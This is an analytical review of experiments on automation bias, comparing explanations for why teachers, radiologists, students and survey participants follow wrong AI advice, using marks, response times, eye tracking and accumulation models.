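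A recent online experiment, like the wheel of fortune, gave some participants a low number and others a high one. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to mark the same student paper out of 100. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from a fictitious program that detects AI-written text. The report put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. For half the teachers in each group, the report also highlighted four ordinary sentences in red and included wording that drew attention to them.

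| Highlighting | Average mark after "7%" | Average mark after "87%" |
|---|---|---|
| No | 73.3 | 60.6 |
| Yes | 71.9 | 51.6 |

The resemblance to the wheel is only partial, because the higher number led to lower marks. If the marks had simply moved towards 87, they would have gone up. Teachers responded to what the number meant, and some of that response may have been reasonable, since a paper written by AI shows little originality on the student's part. Their lower ratings of the paper's logical structure are harder to justify, because structure does not depend on who wrote it. Without any highlighting, those ratings fell from 4.5 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

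Although nobody marked the paper before seeing the report, the spread of the marks shows that the report influenced most teachers. The standard deviation was about 5 points in every group. If the 87% report had lowered half the teachers' marks by 25 points and left the rest unchanged, the average would have fallen by about as much as it did, but the standard deviation would have been nearly 14. If the marks in each group followed a bell curve, the two groups without highlighting overlapped so little that at least 79% of teachers would have given a different mark had they seen the other number.

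Du and colleagues' data cleaning may have made the marks look slightly more uniform. They removed some teachers who had seen the high number, rated the paper's quality highly and strongly believed that AI had written it. These teachers may have answered carelessly, or may have judged the paper's quality separately from who wrote it. Du and colleagues removed only 18 of the original 232 responses for any reason, too few to account for most of the effect.

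The experiment had no group without a report, so it cannot show how much the 87% lowered marks and how much the 7% raised them. The report also did not suggest a mark, so teachers could not have copied the program's answer. Du and colleagues recommend that teachers assess a paper's quality before reading the detection report. That would protect the first mark from the report's influence, but their experiment did not test whether teachers would then revise that mark too much or, like the veterinary radiologists, hardly at all.

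## Which explanations of commission errors can these patterns tell apart?

A pathologist who follows an AI's wrong estimate of 80, on a slide where the correct figure is 50, may have made the mistake in at least four ways:

- Insufficient adjustment: she started from the AI's 80, moved down towards what the slide showed, and stopped too soon.
- Unchecked acceptance: she took the AI's estimate without examining the slide properly.
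- Discounting: she saw that the slide contradicted the AI, but gave what she saw too little weight.
- Reasoned weighting: she gave the AI's estimate as much weight as its record seemed to justify, and it happened to be wrong on this slide.

Versions of all four explanations appear in the literature. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, a study of personnel selection, describes advice as an anchor from which people sometimes adjust too little. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't consult readily available evidence against the system (unchecked acceptance), from strong automation bias, in which they know of such evidence and follow the system anyway (discounting). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they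 think the system's judgment is better than their own. If they have good grounds for thinking the system's judgment is better, following the advice is reasoned weighting.

| Explanation | Final answers | Response time | Information search | Effect of paying for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Between the AI's answer and the unaided one | Slower answers are further from the AI's | Stops once an answer seems plausible | Answers move further from the AI's |
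| Unchecked acceptance | Copies of the AI's answer | Fast, and no slower when the AI is wrong | Little or none | More checking, fewer copies |
| Discounting | Copies, or answers close to the AI's | Slower when the evidence contradicts the AI | Person finds and remembers the contrary evidence | Unclear, since the person has already checked |
| Reasoned weighting | Compromises or copies, depending on how reliable the AI seems | Depends on whether checking seems worthwhile | More when the AI seems less reliable | More checking, fewer copies |

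An answer of 62 could result from insufficient adjustment or reasoned weighting. An answer of 80 could result from unchecked acceptance or a reasoned decision to defer, and discounting could produce either answer.

Reasoned weighting can even explain why someone doesn't look at the slide. Suppose the AI is badly wrong on one slide in 40, and a full check takes three minutes and always reveals the mistake. Checking every slide takes two hours for each mistake found. That is worth doing if a patient's treatment depends on the figure, but perhaps not if the figure is one of thousands in a research database. Paying for accuracy makes checking more worthwhile, so the table gives the same prediction for unchecked acceptance and reasoned weighting.

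A spike in answers at 80, or a hump below 80 with no spike, can narrow the possible explanations, but telling the remaining ones apart requires a record of what people looked at, how long they took or what they knew when they answered.

### Had they looked at the contradicting evidence?

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at before they followed a wrong diagnosis. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and repaired its faults. An automated aid diagnosed each fault for 42 students, and the other 14 worked without it. Readings from the system stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the computer could log which ones each student opened before ordering a repair. The researchers warned the students that the aid was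 not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students who had the aid (43%) followed it. Only one of the 14 students without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so few of the 18 students who followed the aid would have made a mistake on their own.

Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed to check the diagnosis. The other 11 had opened every one, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. A definition of commission errors that assumes people failed to check would therefore miss most of these cases.

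The time students spent on each reading suggests that the 11 were not discounting what they saw. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who followed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students clicked through the readings as they had learned to do but no longer paid attention to them. This is a fifth explanation, and it fits neither weak nor strong automation bias, because the students consulted the evidence but were not aware of what it showed.

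A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this directly. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who followed the aid, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. One knew about all the contradictory readings but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they needed.

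Discounting may have been more common than one case in 11, because the students answered these questions after making their decision. Three of the four with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it had been much lower. They may have barely looked at the number, or they may have noticed the low value, dismissed it, and later remembered a value that fitted their decision. The reading times from the first experiment, which don't depend on memory, suggest inattention.

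The second experiment also gives some evidence about reasoned weighting. If students followed the aid because its record justified doing so, they should have been more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 after 20. The numbers are small, but there is no sign of an increase.

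Seeing the aid fail early had a larger effect. Two of the 44 students who had already seen it make a mistake followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Reasoned weighting predicts this, since a failure is a good reason to trust the aid less. But among students who worked with the aid for longer, trust partly recovered after the early failure, yet they still opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. How much they checked therefore did not simply follow how much they said they trusted the aid.

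Because students had to choose one fault from a list, they could not compromise between their own diagnosis and the aid's. These experiments therefore help explain copying but not partial adjustment.

### Eye movements and missed cancers

Eye tracking can show what people look at without making them click. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten experienced readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme as they judged 60 mammograms. Six weeks later, the readers judged the same mammograms with an AI system that marked suspicious areas. The results appeared in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026, and AuntMinnie reported them in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, down from 71% without AI.

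These are omission errors, in which readers missed a finding, so they don't show how people respond to a wrong answer from the AI. But the eye movements give some evidence about whether people stop looking. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixated 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Multiplying the figures suggests that fixation time fell by about a tenth, while the detection rate fell by nearly half. Reduced looking is unlikely to explain the whole drop in detection. Readers may have looked at a cancer with less attention, or noticed it and taken the lack of an AI mark as a sign that it was harmless.

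The study also included 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, where readers could have made commission errors by following it. The readers' false-alarm rate on these fell from 79% without AI to 61% with it. One possible reason is that the AI gave each mark a score, and low scores may have reassured readers. In AuntMinnie's example of a normal mammogram, the AI's marks had scores of 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two.

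Readers may also have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which always included the AI. That would reduce both false alarms and detected cancers, whatever the AI had marked. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would show whether this happened.

### When people have no answer of their own

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people who often had no answer to adjust. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. They chose details that the AI almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

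In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The percentages of wrong answers below equal 100% minus the other two columns.

| Group | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 35% | 27% | 38% |
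| AI, no payment | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, payment | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, payment | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Without payment, the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. Declined questions fell by 34 points and correct answers by 20, so most of the extra errors replaced an "I don't know".

Insufficient adjustment is a poor explanation for those errors. Someone who doesn't know the turtle's colour has nothing to adjust towards, and no answer lies partway between two colours. These participants presumably adopted the AI's answer, although the main text does not report what share of answers matched it.

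Reasoned weighting predicts adoption here too. The earlier formula for the best weight on the AI's estimate, *h*² / (*h*² + *a*²), approaches 1 as the person's typical error, *h*, becomes much larger than the AI's, *a*. The formula is for numbers, but the same logic applies to colours, because someone who knows nothing about the answer has no reason to discount advice they believe is usually right.

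Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI could not have been sensible delegation, because its answers were usually wrong. But whether it was sensible depends on what participants had reason to believe. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, participants who could consult the AI were 73.5% confident in their answers on average. If their answers really had a 73.5% chance of being right, each would earn 0.735 × 10 − 0.265 × 10 = 4.7 cents on average, so answering made more sense than declining given that confidence. Their confidence was too high, however, and the experiments do not show whether it came from a considered view of AI systems or from seeing a fluent answer on the screen.

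The payments are more revealing about people who did have an answer of their own. In the last experiment, payment doubled the share of correct answers among participants who saw the AI's answer, from 7% to 14%, but made no difference among those who did not. So payment probably made people more willing to trust their own memory of the films over the AI, rather than improving that memory. If so, some unpaid participants must have given up correct answers they could have produced.

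This fits unchecked acceptance, since people can compare the AI's answer with their own memory if they have a reason to. It also fits reasoned weighting, since unpaid participants lose nothing by taking the easiest answer. Even when participants were paid, those who saw the AI's answer were right about half as often as those who did not.

### When the AI's mistake is also the tempting one

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave participants problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

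Participants could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on 53% of the problems it was told to get wrong, and followed its advice on 80% of those.

That 80% is not a rate of wholesale adoption, because the AI's wrong answer was also the one people were tempted to give on their own. Participants without the AI got 54.2% of the problems wrong, and probably gave the tempting answer to many of them.

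The accuracy figures give a better idea of the AI's effect. Participants who could consult an AI that was wrong got 68.5% of the problems wrong, 14.3 points more than those without it. If the AI had no effect unless they consulted it, it added only about 27 errors for every 100 problems on which they did (14.3 / 0.528), although they gave its wrong answer on about 80 of them.

That is still a large effect. Participants overrode the wrong AI on 20% of the problems for which they consulted it, so they answered at most 20% correctly. Without the AI, they would have got at most 47% right (20% + 27%). The AI therefore misled them on at least 57% of the problems they would otherwise have solved (27/47).

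Partial adjustment was rare in the experiments. Across all of them, participants who consulted a wrong AI gave its answer 73.2% of the time, the correct answer 19.7% of the time and some other wrong answer 7.1% of the time, so at most 7.1% of answers were compromises. But a compromise makes little sense in a problem like this, because someone who realises that 10 cents is too much will work out the price again rather than settle on 7 cents.

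Shaw and Nave classify every answer that matched the AI's wrong answer as "cognitive surrender", and every correct answer given after wrong AI advice as "cognitive offloading", meaning that the person used the AI but kept thinking. These terms describe how people reached their answers, but the classification depends only on the answers themselves. A participant who thought hard about the problem, made the usual mistake and then found that the AI had given the same answer would count as having surrendered.

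Another of their experiments combined payment for correct answers with feedback after each problem. Participants given both rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed 92% of its correct ones, compared with 88%. If they had only trusted the AI less, they should have followed fewer of its correct answers too. In the signal-detection terms used earlier for switches, *d*′, which measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, was 1.2 for these participants and 0.3 for the control group.

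One explanation is that participants with payment and feedback checked the AI's answers better, but they were also better at solving the problems. On a problem without AI, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 42% in the control group. People who solve more problems will agree with more correct answers and reject more wrong ones, even if they treat the AI as before. The feedback also helped participants notice when the AI was wrong, so the experiment can't separate the effect of caring more about accuracy from the effect of learning that the AI was unreliable.

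Time pressure is in principle a less ambiguous test. If people accept wrong answers because they don't check them, they should accept more when they have less time to check. Participants followed 72% of the AI's wrong answers with 30 seconds per problem and 75% with unlimited time, which doesn't support unchecked acceptance. However, some participants in the timed group may have run out of time before entering the AI's answer, which would hide an increase. The earlier experiments with time limits were also inconclusive about why people follow wrong advice.

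### A head start, or a biased view of the evidence?

Evidence-accumulation models use both answers and response times to estimate how people reach a decision. They assume that a person gathers evidence for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. Advice can start the person closer to the threshold for agreeing, so that they need less evidence to agree than to disagree, or it can make evidence for agreeing build up faster.

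Suppose an AI wrongly reports a fracture, and a radiologist needs 100 units of evidence to either agree or disagree. The X-ray gives her 65 units a second for disagreeing and 50 for agreeing, so without the AI's report she disagrees after about 1.5 seconds. The report could lead her to wrongly agree in two ways. It could give agreement a head start of 40 units, so that she agrees after 1.2 seconds (60/50), or it could raise the rate for agreement from 50 to 70 units a second, so that she agrees after about 1.4 seconds (100/70).

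The two cases lead to different answers if she becomes more careful and requires 200 units. With the head start, she would need 3.2 seconds to agree (160/50) but 3.1 to disagree (200/65), so she would now get the answer right. With the biased rate, she would still agree, after 2.9 seconds (200/70). More care can overcome a head start, but it helps less when the advice has changed how she sees the evidence.

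A head start could come from starting at the AI's answer and adjusting too little, but reasoned weighting would also produce one. If the AI is usually right, the radiologist should need less evidence to agree with it than to disagree. The head start is a bias only if it is larger than the AI's record justifies. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes using a model of this kind to test whether AI advice biases the starting point, but does not run the test.

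van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, fitted an accumulation model to two experiments with 46 participants each. Participants saw X-rays with a verdict of "fractured" or "not fractured", supposedly from an AI or from people, and quickly agreed or disagreed. In the first experiment, they agreed with 82% of correct verdicts and 26% of wrong ones. The researchers found that people needed slightly more evidence before deciding about an AI's verdict than about a human one, and concluded that they had a much larger prior preference for agreeing with advice from either source.

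The evidence for that preference is weaker than it seems. The table shows the estimated distance to each threshold when the advice came from the AI. A shorter distance means the person needs less evidence to reach that threshold.

| Experiment | AI's verdict | Distance to agreeing | Distance to disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 3.90 | 3.83 |
| 1 | Wrong | 2.84 | 4.57 |
| 2 | Correct | 4.37 | 3.01 |
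| 2 | Wrong | 3.03 | 4.43 |

A person has any head start toward agreeing with the AI before examining the X-ray. They can't yet know whether the verdict is correct, so the head start should be about the same for correct and wrong verdicts. In the second experiment, however, the distance was always shorter to the mistaken response, whether that was disagreeing with a correct verdict or agreeing with a wrong one. Averaged over correct and wrong verdicts, the distances to agreeing and disagreeing were almost equal (3.70 and 3.72). The first experiment gives better evidence of a head start, with average distances of 3.37 to agreeing and 4.20 to disagreeing. The AI was right 64% of the time in that experiment, so some head start was justified.

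Different combinations of settings in an accumulation model can fit the same data almost equally well. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of these models in traffic research, warns that the starting point, threshold and rate can trade off against one another, which limits what a comparison of models can establish. An apparent head start may therefore partly reflect a difference in the threshold or rate.

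In *Automated decision aids* (Loft and colleagues, 2023), participants judged whether aircraft were on course for a conflict, with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time. They made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they worked without one, and the increase was larger with the 95% aid. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matched cases without an aid, so the advice had affected them even though they rejected it.

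According to the fitted model, participants treated the 95% aid's advice as direct evidence for its answer, but used the 75% aid mainly as an adviser. People who trusted an aid more also treated its advice more as direct evidence. Reasoned weighting and unchecked acceptance both predict that people will rely more on a more reliable aid. Unchecked acceptance predicts this because people have little reason to check an aid that is rarely wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the aid's influence with what its record justifies, and test whether that influence shrinks when the aircraft are clearly on a different course from the one its advice implies.
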